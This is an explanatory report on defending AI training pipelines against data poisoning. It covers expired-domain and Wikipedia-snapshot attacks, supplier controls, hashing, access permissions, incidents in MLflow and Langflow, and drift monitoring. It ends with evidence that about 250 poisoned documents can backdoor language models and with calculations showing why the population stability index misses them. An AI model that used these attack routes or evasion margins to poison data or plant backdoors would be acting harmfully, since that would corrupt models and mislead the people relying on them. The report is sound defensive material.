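Some image datasets are too large to distribute as files, or raise copyright and privacy problems. Their curators instead publish a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Split-view poisoning exploits the fact that the images can change between curation and download. An attacker may be able to replace them without breaking into a server, because anyone can buy a web domain that has expired.

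Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how much of ten web-scale datasets an attacker could control by buying expired domains. They checked which domains had expired, priced the ones for sale and counted the images on each. For less than $60 a year, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in any of the ten. A budget of $1,000 bought between 0.02% and 0.79%, depending on the dataset. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed, but even on the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total, because collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year.

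Carlini and colleagues tested whether shares this small were enough to poison a model. They replaced images in their own copy of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned pictures, and trained a model on it. For each target picture, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The model gave 60% of the targets the wrong label. In a second test, an image safety filter wrongly flagged 90% of the targets as indecent. Each test had only ten targets, so the percentages are rough, but they show that an attacker on a small budget can succeed.

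The team also bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests, returning only error messages. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They found no sign that anyone had poisoned the datasets this way before. In the CC3M dataset, the only suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was serving advertisements.

The remedy is for the curator to publish a hash of each image as it was at curation, and for the downloader to discard any image that doesn't match. This stops the expired-domain attack completely, as long as users run the check, but it also discards a lot of good data. Of CC3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Websites often resize and re-encode images, and changing a single pixel changes the hash. To exclude a few poisoned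 images, a strict check would therefore reject about 60% of those still available.

A perceptual hash stays the same when a picture changes only slightly, so it would keep more harmlessly changed pictures than a strict check that rejects any change. But an attacker can craft a harmful picture to match the perceptual hash of a harmless one, so Carlini and colleagues don't consider perceptual hashing a meaningful defence. NSA and its partners suggest that curators periodically download the contents of their own lists again and remove or review whatever has changed. Curators who review the changes can keep harmlessly changed pictures that a strict check would reject, but someone has to check them.

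### Frontrunning and the timing of snapshots

Developers who train on Wikipedia normally use an official snapshot instead of crawling the live site. Editors revert much vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random time will probably be gone before the next snapshot. In a frontrunning attack, the attacker edits a page just before the snapshot copies it. An editor may fix the page soon afterwards, but the snapshot keeps the false version.

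Wikipedia's snapshot schedule was predictable enough for an attacker to time malicious edits. English Wikipedia started its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month and worked through the articles in a known order at a steady speed, so Carlini and colleagues could usually estimate when a snapshot would reach a given article to within about half an hour. They combined these timings with 18 months of edit history, without editing anything themselves, and estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles.

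That figure doesn't account for limits on how fast one account can edit or blocks on accounts that misbehave, so an attacker would be unlikely to reach it across the whole encyclopedia. An attacker targeting a dozen articles is less constrained by those limits and can try again if an edit is removed too early. Smaller encyclopedias were often easier targets. Across the other languages in the study, the median estimate was 8.2% and the highest 25.3%.

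Hashes don't help here because the snapshot itself contains the false edit. Two remedies make the attacker keep the edit in place for longer. The first is to copy articles in random order. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so if the snapshot took 24 hours, an edit made at a random moment would fail for roughly 90% of the articles (1 − 2.5/24). The second is to delay release while trusted moderators correct what they find. Editors reverted about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day delay would cut the surviving vandalism to a fifth. Only trusted moderators should be able to make changes during this time, or an attacker could use the delay to delete true material.

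Both remedies depend on somebody noticing the edit. They do little to protect a page that few people read, or to stop a subtle change that looks correct. An attacker with many accounts could also keep restoring the same edit, which would weaken the protection that random order provides.

### What curators have changed since 2023

Carlini and colleagues told the curators of all ten datasets what they had found, and six datasets now come with SHA-256 hashes of their images. The team also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the downloading tool that made about three quarters of the requests they logged. People don't always check published hashes. Two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, both had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

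Three large datasets released after the study first appeared, including Falcon RefinedWeb, still had no hashes for their images. Some curators also still publish lists of web addresses. *Open by default*, the project catalogue of the German non-profit LAION, includes a video dataset with 1.3 billion addresses.

Wikipedia's snapshots have also changed, though not in the ways the study proposed. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* now lists one snapshot a month instead of two, and directs users from the old files to a new export format. It doesn't mention a random order or a review period before release. Monthly snapshots give an attacker fewer chances, but each chance may be just as predictable.

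A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since it was hashed, but the file may have been harmful from the start. In early 2023, LAION computed hashes for LAION-5B, a list of links to more than five billion pictures. That December, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to suspected child abuse images. LAION withdrew the dataset and compared its hashes with lists held by child protection organisations. LAION (2024) reports 2,236 matches, many of them probably dead links. These images may not have been planted deliberately, and nobody had swapped them, so anyone who downloaded one would have found that its hash matched.

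The same hashes made the clean-up possible, because LAION could find and remove the links without opening the images, so a hash list is useful for recalling bad records as well as detecting changes. LAION describes these as MD5 hashes, and people can make two different files with the same MD5 hash. Someone who buys an expired domain after curation still can't practically match the hash of an existing picture. But someone who owned the page all along could make a harmless picture and a harmful one with the same hash, show the curator the harmless one, and replace it later. SHA-256 has no known weakness of this kind.

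### Freshly crawled pages and agreement between sites

Hashes can't verify a page that a crawler has just found, because there is no trusted earlier version to compare it with. The company can hash its own copy, but that only records what the page contained that day. Comparing the copy with a second visit can't reliably show tampering, since news pages, prices and comments change constantly for ordinary reasons. The site's TLS certificate doesn't help either. It shows which domain sent the page, and Carlini and colleagues easily got certificates for the expired domains they had bought.

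Material from real sabotage tools has already entered crawled data this way. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, for the output of three such tools. The tools were Poison Fountain and two tarpits, which trap crawlers in endless mazes of generated pages. The search found 564 documents, and one tarpit page had also reached FineWeb, a published training dataset. These amounts are tiny and don't show that any model was harmed, but a hash check on the archive would pass all 564 documents because they are genuine parts of it.

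A list of approved websites offers limited protection, because a trusted site may publish text by strangers. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then put test comments into saved copies and ran these through typical text extraction and filtering. They estimate that comments could poison about 0.13% of the crawl's documents, roughly double Wikipedia's share of one large training dataset. They count every page with comments as open to an attacker, but some sites require an account or have moderators, so the true share is probably lower.

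For crawled data, Carlini and colleagues suggest checking that multiple sites agree, and NSA and its partners recommend the same check. A developer might accept a caption for a picture only if the same pairing appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them. Neither group says how many sites are enough or reports a test of the method. The rule also discards true information that only one site has, such as a local newspaper's report of a faulty car seat. The sites must be independent, because fifty copies of one news agency story are a single source, and a program can fake agreement by posting the same comment on fifty sites.

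### Bought data, outsourced labels, synthetic data and feedback

When a company buys data, it can put its intake requirements in the contract. The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) calls the general approach "Know Your Supplier". NCSC-NZ advises buyers to investigate a vendor's security and the vendor's own suppliers, require prompt incident reports, and write security duties into the agreement. The most useful terms against poisoning are a signed hash list with every delivery, notice before the supplier changes its sources, and a deadline for reporting a compromise, because the buyer may otherwise learn of it only after training.

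NSA and its partners want dataset curators to certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material when it was published. This is in addition to the supplier's certificate about known compromised data. The curator's certificate covers more, but no curator can be sure of this for billions of records. Each certificate should include the dataset's hash, since otherwise it may describe a different version from the one being ingested.

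A supplier can certify a dataset after a random inspection that missed every poisoned record. If 300 of a million records are poisoned and the supplier inspects 3,000 at random, there is a 41% chance that the sample contains none of the poisoned ones. Reducing that chance to 5% would mean inspecting about 10,000. Inspectors may also fail to recognise poisoned records in the sample, because clean-label poisoned records look correct. A buyer should therefore ask how many records the supplier inspected, how it chose them and what the inspectors were looking for.

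Labels from an outside firm need the same treatment as bought data. The contract can require a worker's identifier on every label, a second worker to label a random sample independently, and notice of any subcontracting. Many firms also mix test items with known answers into the work. These catch careless workers, but a bribed worker who mislabels only one brand's car seats will pass unless the test items include that brand.

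For synthetic data, the register should list the model that generated it and the model's version as the source, along with any documents the model worked from. NCSC-NZ prefers real data because generation can introduce bias. It is less clear that real data is safer from poisoning, since a company may control its own generator but not the strangers who write real reviews. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite poisoned passages, the crudest attacks disappeared, but about two thirds of the planted claims meant to change a model's beliefs survived. Rewritten text should therefore get no higher a trust rating than the text it came from.

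User feedback has no outside supplier to sign it, but a company can still treat it as a source by giving it an owner, collecting ratings into dated batches and holding each batch before training. The company then assesses whether it can trust the accounts that submit the ratings. Limiting the number of ratings per account makes manipulation harder, though someone with many accounts can get around the limit.

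### Provenance formats and signing tools

A provenance record is more useful when programs can read it and the recipient can verify it. Content Credentials provide such records for pictures, video and other media. The creator's software attaches a signed record of a file's origin and edits, and later tampering with the file or the record invalidates the signature. NSA and its partners recommend Content Credentials, but like other provenance records, they can't prove that the content is true. A missing record is also weak evidence against a file, since many legitimate files never had one.

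NCSC-NZ recommends that organisations require an AI bill of materials, which is a list of a system's components. SPDX and CycloneDX, two formats that software companies already use for such lists, now have fields for datasets and models. If a dataset turns out to be bad, a company with these lists can look up which of its products depend on it. However, a supplier can list only what it knows, and one that bought its data from a broker may not know the original source.

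NSA and its partners recommend digital signature methods that should withstand quantum computers. They want the original dataset signed, and each revision signed by the person who made it. Sigstore, a free open-source tool, links a signature to an existing login and records it in a public log, so small teams don't have to protect a long-lived private key. Carlini and colleagues propose public logs for the dataset lists too, so that a dishonest or hacked curator couldn't secretly give one customer a different list from everyone else.

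There is little evidence that people use these tools for datasets. In March 2026 NCSC-NZ said that methods for showing every change since a dataset's creation were still under development. Croissant is a newer format that describes a dataset's files and can include their hashes. It appears on the page of one of LAION's image datasets on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models and data. In *hash in the metadata*, on that dataset's discussion board, a user (qqlu1992, 2023) asked how to check the hash.

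## Protecting data from unauthorised change inside the pipeline

After someone accepts and signs a dataset at intake, weeks may pass before a model trains on it. In that time, people and programs open, clean and convert the files and copy them to other machines. Any of these people or programs could change the data, and the intake signature will reveal the change only if someone checks the files against it again.

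### How approved data changes after intake

An insider has the simplest way to poison data inside the pipeline. A data engineer who has permission to correct labels can use the same tool to mislabel a few hundred reviews of one brand's car seats.

An outside attacker needs a credential and usually steals a valid one. IBM's *Becoming the trainer*, a study of attacks on training infrastructure, lists file shares, internal wikis, employees' computers and public sites such as GitHub among the places where attackers find them. Service credentials, the passwords and keys that programs use to log in to other systems, are especially useful to attackers because they often stay valid for months and a login at night attracts no attention.

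An attacker can also corrupt a job without stealing its credential. OWASP points out that data-processing libraries and the training framework can run in the development environment, where the training data is. If an attacker gets malicious code into one of those libraries, the nightly cleaning job will run it with the job's permissions.

A changed cleaning script can also defeat later hash checks, because the pipeline computes a new hash after cleaning, and that hash will match the poisoned files.

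Orchestration platforms add to the danger because they often have permission to write almost everywhere. A scheduler runs tasks that read raw files, write clean ones and start training. Giving the scheduler one account with access to all the storage is less work than giving each task its own, and it prevents workflows from failing for lack of a permission. eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* reports that clusters running Ray, an open-source framework that spreads AI workloads over many machines, often have broad privileges, so a single misconfiguration can give an attacker wide access.

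*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes attackers who exploited Ray's job interface, which did not require a login because its maintainers intend it only for strictly controlled networks. But the researchers counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, some of them decoys. The attackers submitted jobs as any user would, and used Ray's scheduler to run their code on every machine in a cluster. One server gave access to a 240 GB archive of source code, models and datasets. The attackers mainly wanted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, and the researchers report no altered training data.

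### Separate stores and narrow permissions

OWASP recommends storing training data separately and restricting access to the people who work with it directly. Application engineers, for example, may need to read the data but not change it. A company can apply the same rule, known as least privilege, to its jobs. The table shows one possible arrangement for the car-seat reviews. "Add" means an account can create new files but can't overwrite or delete existing ones.

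| Account | Raw store | Work area | Approved store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake job | Add | None | None |
| Cleaning job | Read | Read and write | None |
| Release job | None | Read | Add |
| Training job | None | None | Read |
| Data engineers | Read | Read and write | Read |
| Scheduler | None | None | None |

With these permissions, someone who steals the training job's credential can read the dataset but can't poison it. The scheduler starts the other jobs but has no access to the data. An attacker who takes over the scheduler might still use it to start a job under another account, so each account should run only approved code. The cleaning job remains a risk because it has to write data, and the release job will copy poisoned output into the approved store if nobody examines it first.

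The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors of orchestration platforms to verify that access controls restrict "unauthorized modification" of datasets. Under a literal reading, a company could meet that requirement even if one account had permission to write everywhere, because every change that account made would be authorised. An auditor would learn more by asking which accounts can write to the approved store and why each needs that access.

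### Two-person approval

Some staff need permission to release datasets or edit cleaning scripts. If a second person must approve each change, one dishonest engineer or stolen password is not enough to corrupt the data. For material that shapes an AI agent's behaviour after pretraining, such as feedback datasets and configuration files, OWASP recommends separate roles for writing, reviewing and deploying changes. The same separation works for other datasets and should also cover pipeline code, because someone who can't edit records may still be able to write a filter that removes them.

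Reviewers can read a one-line change to a filter, but not a new dataset version with 200,000 altered records. Software should therefore show them how many records a change adds, alters and removes, with a random sample of each. Reviewers might approve the "buckle" filter from its code alone, but most would stop if they saw that it removed 1,900 reviews, nearly all of them complaints.

The approval should include the hash of the version the reviewer saw. Otherwise, the author could get approval for a harmless version and then release a different one. Even with the hash, busy reviewers sometimes approve changes they haven't read, and two people can collude. People also can't approve every batch in a pipeline that takes in new data each hour, so the company has to approve the source and the code in advance and leave the individual batches to automated monitoring.

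### Versions, signed revisions and logs

Overwriting a file destroys the evidence of what it contained. Versioned storage keeps the old file and saves the new one separately. NSA and its partners apply this even to routine edits. If a pipeline permanently resizes, crops or flips an image, they want the result stored as a new entry and the change documented. For orchestration platforms, the Cloud Security Alliance also expects workflows, prompt templates and configuration files to be versioned.

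Keeping versions of both data and code lets an engineer check the cleaning by repeating it. The engineer runs the approved script on the raw files, on a separate machine with clean copies of the libraries, and compares the hash of the output with the hash of the approved dataset. If they differ, something other than the script may have changed the data, such as a malicious library on the original machine. The test works only if the script produces identical output every time, so any random choices in it must be repeatable.

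An investigator can use signed revisions to find out whose key was used to approve each change, so the keys need protection too. If a job's signing key is on the same machine as the job, an attacker who takes over the job can use the key to sign poisoned data. People should therefore sign releases with keys that the pipeline can't use.

An attacker with enough access will also want to edit the log of who changed what. NSA and its partners recommend an append-only ledger, a log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Each new entry can include a hash of the previous one. Altering an entry changes its hash, which then no longer matches the copy in the next entry, so an attacker would have to rewrite every later entry to hide the change. The agencies write that such a ledger helps ensure that "no single entity can undetectably manipulate the data". This holds only if no single administrator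 controls the ledger, its signing keys and all the copies.

The agencies accept that a company may need to delete old data. The company can delete the record and keep the log entry, so an investigator can still see who deleted the record and when.

Logs are more useful if software raises an alert while there is still time to act. OWASP gives data manipulation outside office hours as an example of suspicious activity. This test works better for people than for automated jobs, which often run at night, so alerts about jobs should compare their activity with their schedule. A company should also get an immediate alert when an account writes to the approved store for the first time, or when a new version appears there without a matching approval.

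The log should be kept on a different system from the platform it describes. In the attacks that Lumelsky and Elbaz investigated, Ray's own dashboard showed the graphics processors as idle while a hidden program was using them to mine cryptocurrency.

### Combining many hashes into one

A dataset may consist of thousands of files, and checking each against its own stored hash means protecting thousands of hashes. A program can combine them into a single hash, called the root, that depends on every file. In this invented example, the company approves four files on 12 November: the reviews, their labels, a set of sample answers and the script that turns them into training examples. Before training on 20 November, the program recomputes the hashes. The table shortens each hash to four characters.

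| Item | 12 November | 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 4f9a | 4f9a |
| Labels | c27e | **3a18** |
| Sample answers | 81d3 | 81d3 |
| Script | 0b65 | 0b65 |
| Reviews and labels combined | a90c | **f6b2** |
| Sample answers and script combined | 5ee1 | 5ee1 |
| Root | d374 | **72cd** |

The program combines two hashes by joining them end to end and hashing the result. It does this for each pair of files, then once more for the two combined hashes to get the root. This structure is called a Merkle tree.

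Between the two dates, someone changed one label in the second file from "complaint" to "praise". This changed the file's hash, the combined hash above it and then the root. The program can detect the change by comparing only d374 with 72cd. If the company also kept the other approved hashes, the program can find the changed file by following the mismatches down from the root. In a dataset of a million files, finding one changed file this way takes about 20 steps, although the program must first read every file to compute its current hash. Adding or removing a file also changes the root.

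An attacker who can rewrite the stored root can defeat this check. Anyone can compute a hash, so the attacker changes the label, computes the new root, 72cd, and replaces the stored d374 with it. On 20 November, the two roots match, so the program starts training on the altered data.

The approved root therefore has to be somewhere that an attacker inside the pipeline can't write. The company can store it under a separate account, sign it with a key that never enters the pipeline, or send a copy to someone outside, such as its auditor. The outside copy still helps if the attacker steals the signing key, because a forged root won't match it. A signature alone doesn't stop an attacker from restoring an old version of the dataset with its genuine signed root, perhaps a version from before the company removed some bad records. The check should therefore require the root of the version approved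 for this training run. Like any hash, the root can't reveal changes made before the company computed it.

### Stopping the run before training

NSA and its partners recommend verifying the dataset's certificate when a training run accesses the database. If the check fails, they recommend aborting the training and auditing the whole database for changes. When the check uses a root, the training job gets the expected value from the approval record, computes the actual value from the files and stops if the two differ.

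The check should run in the training environment, and the people who prepare the data or edit the workflow should not be able to change it. An attacker could also replace a file after it is checked but before it is read. Copying the data to read-only storage, then checking it and training on it there, prevents this.

Checking takes time because the program has to read all the data. At one gigabyte per second, a ten-terabyte dataset takes nearly three hours, or about eight minutes if 20 machines share the work. This is short compared with most large training runs. The pressure to continue after a mismatch is probably a harder problem, because expensive machines are idle and the most likely cause is that a colleague saved a file in a different format. The company should decide in advance who may override the check, and should choose someone who is not waiting for the model.

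### What encryption does and does not protect

Encryption makes data unreadable to anyone without the key, but it doesn't always reveal changes. With some encryption methods, flipping one bit of the encrypted file flips the same bit of the decrypted file. The characters 0 and 1 differ by a single bit in ordinary text formats, so if a file marks complaints with 0 and praise with 1, an attacker who knows the position of a label can reverse it without the key.

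Authenticated encryption protects data from unauthorised change. It uses the secret key to compute a short code for each piece of encrypted data, and the software refuses to decrypt anything that doesn't match its code. The NSA and its partners call AES-256 the de facto industry standard, but that name specifies only the cipher and the key length. AES-256 is authenticated in GCM mode but not in XTS mode, which is common for encrypting whole disks.

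The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to verify that orchestration systems encrypt data "to prevent unauthorized tampering". A company that answers "We use AES-256" has not shown that its encryption does this, so the auditor should ask which mode it uses. In its equivalent check under DSP-23, the alliance describes the purpose of encryption more accurately, as preventing unauthorised access.

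Anyone with valid write access can poison encrypted data, whichever encryption mode is used. Storage systems usually encrypt and decrypt files automatically for any account with permission. If an attacker uses a stolen credential to save a poisoned file, the system encrypts it and adds a valid authentication code.

Encryption can make an attack harder to plan, since an attacker who can't read the records will struggle to choose which ones to change. This only works against insiders if the data stays hidden during processing. OWASP suggests hiding training data from model engineers in this way where the technology allows. NSA and its partners recommend secure enclaves, which are isolated areas for processing sensitive data, partly to keep the data unaltered during computation.

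### Failures in MLflow and Langflow

MLflow is an open-source platform for managing machine learning models from development to deployment. In one configuration, its upload system did not check whether a user had permission to write to a particular file. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-2651 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, attackers could overwrite other users' artifacts (stored files such as models). The entry lists poisoned models and malicious code among the possible results. MLflow fixed the flaw in version 3.10.0.

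The missing control was least privilege for each file. Comparing files with a signed root kept outside MLflow would have exposed an overwritten file before anyone loaded it. There is no confirmed case of altered data. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-2651 (GCVE-0-2026-2651)* (2026), a record of the same flaw, lists its exploitation status as "poc" (proof of concept), meaning someone had demonstrated the attack.

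SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* reports that attackers exploited another MLflow flaw to steal cloud credentials within hours of the flaw receiving its official number. The default server left part of its interface open without a login. The article does not report any changes to data, but a stolen credential may let the thief change data later, and how much depends on the credential's permissions.

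An attack through Langflow, a tool for building workflows around language models, does appear to have changed data. The Hacker News' *New ENCFORGE Ransomware Targets AI* (2026) explains that versions before 1.3.0 let anyone who could reach the server run code on it without logging in. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed the flaw in May 2025 as one that attackers were exploiting. In July 2026, the security company Sysdig reported that an attacker had entered an unpatched server this way and then carried out a destructive extortion attack on a database. Sysdig believes that a language model ran the whole operation. The attack used the database's own encryption function to do the damage. Sysdig also mentions planted text, so part of the environment may have been a decoy.

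The attacker later returned to the same server with ransomware called ENCFORGE, which Sysdig says targets about 180 file types. Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* names two common training dataset formats among them. This doesn't show that ENCFORGE encrypted anyone's training data.

Langflow lacked a login requirement, and the server's owner had left a known flaw unpatched on a machine open to the internet. Versioned copies that the server's accounts can't overwrite would let a company restore files after such an attack. Ransomware is easy to notice because the attacker demands payment. An attacker who got in the same way and changed 200 labels would leave the files readable, and the company might discover the change only by comparing the files with a root that the attacker couldn't rewrite.

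## Monitoring data for anomalies

A trusted root can show that nobody has changed an approved dataset, but many pipelines also take in new data every day, and there is no approved copy to compare it with. A company can instead check whether each new batch looks normal. It computes chosen measures on data it trusts and on each batch, and investigates when the difference passes a threshold. These measures describe whole batches, whereas sanitisation scores and removes single records.

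This kind of monitoring is good at finding engineering mistakes and crude poisoning. It is much worse at finding small amounts of poison, which experiments published in October 2025 suggest can be enough to compromise a model.

### What to measure

The most basic check is whether records have the expected form. A schema lists the fields in a record and the values each may take, such as a star rating from 1 to 5. TensorFlow, a free machine learning toolkit, includes a validation tool that can write a first schema from existing data. This schema is only a best effort, and engineers are expected to review it. The review matters for security because a schema inferred from data that already contains a false category will accept that category.

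Text needs a different measure because a false review can have a normal format. A program can convert each review into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that reviews about similar things get similar numbers. It sorts the trusted reviews into, say, 50 groups by similarity and records each group's share of the total. When a new batch arrives, the program assigns each review to the nearest group and compares the batch's shares with the recorded ones.

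The table applies five common measures to the car-seat reviews.

| Measure | A change that might cause an alert | Poison that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | A rating of 6 on a five-star scale | False reviews in the correct format |
| Label balance | Complaints fall from 30% of reviews to 20% | False praise for one brand, offset by false complaints about another |
| Duplicate rate | The same sentence appears in 90 reviews | Copies that a program has reworded |
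| Volume per contributor | One account posts 60 reviews in a week | One review from each of 60 accounts |
| Embedding groups | The share of reviews about buckles doubles | False reviews spread over the usual topics |

An attacker who avoids changing one measure may still change another. Sixty new accounts that each post one review would pass the volume check, but a count of accounts less than a week old would reveal them. A company therefore benefits from tracking several unrelated measures, although each one adds false alarms.

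### Setting the baseline

The baseline should come from data that somebody has examined, because if it contains poison, the monitor will treat the poison as normal. Accepted releases are a safer baseline than last month's data if people have read a random sample of them. The company can sign the baseline and store it with the approved root. Each source needs its own baseline, since a large change in a small source barely alters the total.

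Normal data also varies with the calendar. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes a validation system at Meta, where people use its apps differently at weekends and on big shopping days. A monitor that compares each day only with the day before, or with a single average of the past, raises an alarm at these expected changes. The Meta system compares a new day's data with many earlier days separately, so a Saturday can match previous Saturdays even if it differs greatly from Friday.

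### Running the checks inside an orchestrated job

In a scheduled pipeline, validation is a task that runs between data collection and training. TensorFlow's *The ExampleValidator TFX Pipeline Component* describes a typical arrangement in which one component computes statistics for the batch, another supplies the schema, and the validator compares the two and lists any anomalies. The validator can also compare successive batches to detect drift. For a categorical field, TensorFlow measures drift as the largest change in any category's share, and the engineer sets the threshold through experimentation and knowledge of the data.

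Airflow users can run similar checks with Great Expectations, an open-source tool in which engineers write rules such as "this column has no empty values". Astronomer's *Orchestrate Great Expectations with Airflow* describes three kinds of validation task and recommends the most elaborate one for teams that want Slack or email messages. The sample code for that task leaves the list of messages empty, so a team that copies it gets no messages until someone fills in the list.

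A failed check does not necessarily stop the job. In Dagster, another orchestration platform, later steps run by default even when a check on their input fails, according to Dagster's *Testing assets with asset checks*. An engineer has to switch on blocking for each check. According to Dagster's *Asset checks*, blocking works only if the check reports an error rather than a warning, and if the check produces no result, the later steps still run and Dagster logs a warning. A validation script that crashes or skips a batch without reporting anything could therefore let the batch through, so it is safer for the release job to require a recorded pass than to look for a recorded failure.

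A check can also run too late. One of Dagster's examples updates the data at midnight and checks it at six in the morning. That is reasonable for a sales report that people read at nine, but a training run that started at two would use unchecked data.

### The population stability index

A monitor has to reduce many changed shares to one number before it can apply a threshold. Banks often use the population stability index to check whether current loan applicants still resemble the people whose records they used to build a credit model. The program divides the data into bins, such as labels, price bands or embedding groups, and computes

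index = sum over bins of (q − p) × ln(q/p)

where p is a bin's share of the baseline, q is its share of the new batch, and ln is the natural logarithm. The index is zero when all the shares are the same, and any change makes it larger.

Suppose complaints fall from 30% of reviews to 20% and praise rises from 70% to 80%. Complaints contribute (0.2 − 0.3) × ln(0.2/0.3), or 0.041, and praise contributes (0.8 − 0.7) × ln(0.8/0.7), or 0.013. The index is 0.054.

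By custom, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and a higher value means a substantial one. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) traces these thresholds to an earlier textbook. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper threshold at 0.2. On either scale, losing a third of the complaints counts as no substantial change. The index would not reach 0.1 until complaints fell below 17% of reviews.

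These levels have little theory behind them. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that people use them without considering how often they cause false alarms or miss changes, and *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) calls the constants arbitrary. The main problem is that the index also depends on the number of records and bins. If a batch of n records comes from the same population as a large baseline and the program uses k bins, the index averages about (k − 1)/n by chance. With ten bins, that is 0.09 for 100 records and 0.000009 for a million. An alert level of 0.1 would flag roughly a third of batches of 100 from the same population, but in a batch of a million it would miss changes thousands of times larger than chance produces.

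Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a way to set a threshold for the index that suits the batch size. A program draws many random batches of that size from the baseline shares, computes the index for each, and sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of them exceed. For about 5,000 records in ten bins, the threshold is near 0.003 instead of 0.1.

With large batches, however, a threshold set this way flags changes too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. This change is statistically significant under a standard test, although few bankers would consider it meaningful. Real data often changes this much, so a company with large batches has to choose between constant alerts and a threshold that misses small changes, where an attacker can hide poison.

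A category that is missing from either the baseline or the new batch makes the index infinite. A poisoning check should raise a separate alert that names any new category, because the name of an unfamiliar brand, for example, is easier to investigate than an infinite score.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

How much these blind spots matter depends on how much poison an attacker needs. Earlier pretraining experiments usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so reaching the same percentage would take an unrealistic amount of poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than the percentage. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing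 Institute, the University of Oxford and ETH Zurich.

The team trained models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model read about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into the training text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

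The poisoned data created a simple backdoor that made the model produce gibberish in response to a certain phrase. To measure success, the team gave each model 300 passages with and without the phrase and compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of its output. If perplexity rose by more than 50 when the phrase was present, the text was visibly damaged.

With 250 documents, the backdoor worked in models of every size, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. With 100 documents, the backdoor did not work. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

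Other tests showed the same pattern. The team planted a backdoor in a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights, which made it switch from English to German. They varied the poison from 0.1% to 5% of the data, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In fine-tuning, they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

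These are strong results for the behaviours the team tested, but gibberish and a change of language do limited harm. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for harder aims such as planting flaws in code or bypassing safety training. The largest model in the study is small by the standards of 2026. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later studied backdoors in agents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also examines how the effects of poisoning change across four model sizes, but its scaling results measure performance on clean text, so they don't show how many poisoned documents a backdoor needs.

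Souly and colleagues also did not show that the pretraining backdoors survive the full training that turns a raw model into a product. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language backdoor. In a simple imitation of safety training, the team taught the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This almost removed the backdoor from the 6.9-billion-weight model, and 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. Developers who don't know what a backdoor does can't target it so precisely. The study therefore doesn't show that 250 documents can compromise any model, but it is good evidence that defenders shouldn't rely on a dataset's size for protection.

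### Why the index misses 250 documents

The index measures shares, so the same 250 documents become harder to detect as the dataset grows. Suppose a monitor divides the largest model's training data into bins, and all the poison falls into one bin that holds 10% of the data. The poison raises that bin's share from 10% to about 10.00015%. The index is then about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, which is billions of times smaller than an alert level of 0.1.

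No threshold could detect the attack without also flagging nearly every clean corpus. If the corpus has 200 million documents and the monitor uses ten bins, chance differences alone give an average index of about 4.5 × 10⁻⁸, roughly two thousand times the poison's effect on the index.

Monitoring each source separately makes the poisoning easier to detect. Suppose all 250 documents join one source that previously had 5,000, and again fall into a bin that held 10%. The bin grows from 500 documents to 750, and its share of the new total of 5,250 is 14.3%. The index is about 0.017, which is nearly a billion times larger than before but still well below 0.1. It would take about 700 poisoned documents in that source to raise the index to 0.1.

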